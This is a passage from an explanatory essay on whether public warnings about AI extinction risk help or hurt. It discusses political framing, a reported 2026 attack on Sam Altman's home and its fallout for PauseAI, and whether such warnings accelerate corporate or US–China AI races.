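As an issue grows, the people who first raised it have less control over how others describe it. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology tycoons of building bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction. For years, advocates had wanted leading politicians to mention extinction. Ossoff mentioned it while attacking the rich, much as Leicht would expect, and his wording could make the risk sound like a Democratic complaint.

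Leicht worries that a badly run popular movement could waste experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, Transformer reports. Wider political involvement can also discourage participation. Battiston and colleagues found that two of three statements by a fictional politician made people less willing to sign a petition.

A larger audience also includes people whom no organization can supervise. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat group of PauseAI, a protest organization, over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. An article in Transformer argues that organized campaigning gives angry people a better outlet, and that decades of climate activism haven't produced comparable violence. One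 attack isn't enough evidence to tell whether warnings about extinction make violence more likely, but it can damage groups that had no part in it.

### Whether warnings speed up competition

Some people in AI safety used to avoid publicity because they feared, with some reason, that describing a technology as dangerously powerful would make others want to build it. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the risk of extinction to a wide audience and partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about extinction, had done more than anyone else to accelerate work on human-level AI.

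This testimony is about a few founders and investors, who have a reason to emphasize their concern for safety because it makes starting an AI company sound responsible. Deep learning was also advancing quickly by 2015, so others might have founded a similar company without Bostrom's book. Still, if a warning persuades one billionaire to enter the field, that can matter more than making a million voters worry.

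The same effect is probably much smaller for public warnings in 2026. Investors already know that AI is powerful, and an ordinary voter who hears warnings about extinction can't start a competing company. Warnings also seem to make the public more hostile to the industry. Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought AI executives' warnings about jobs and other dangers had reinforced people's anxieties.

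Competition between countries is a more plausible danger. A politician who learns that AI could be decisive may conclude that the United States must build it before China does. The argument about loss of control is a reason not to race, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't control. But the politician has to remember that argument as well as the claim that AI is powerful. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning legislators' staff to read a warning that either explains the risk of losing control or leaves it out, then asking whether they would rather speed up American development or negotiate limits with China.
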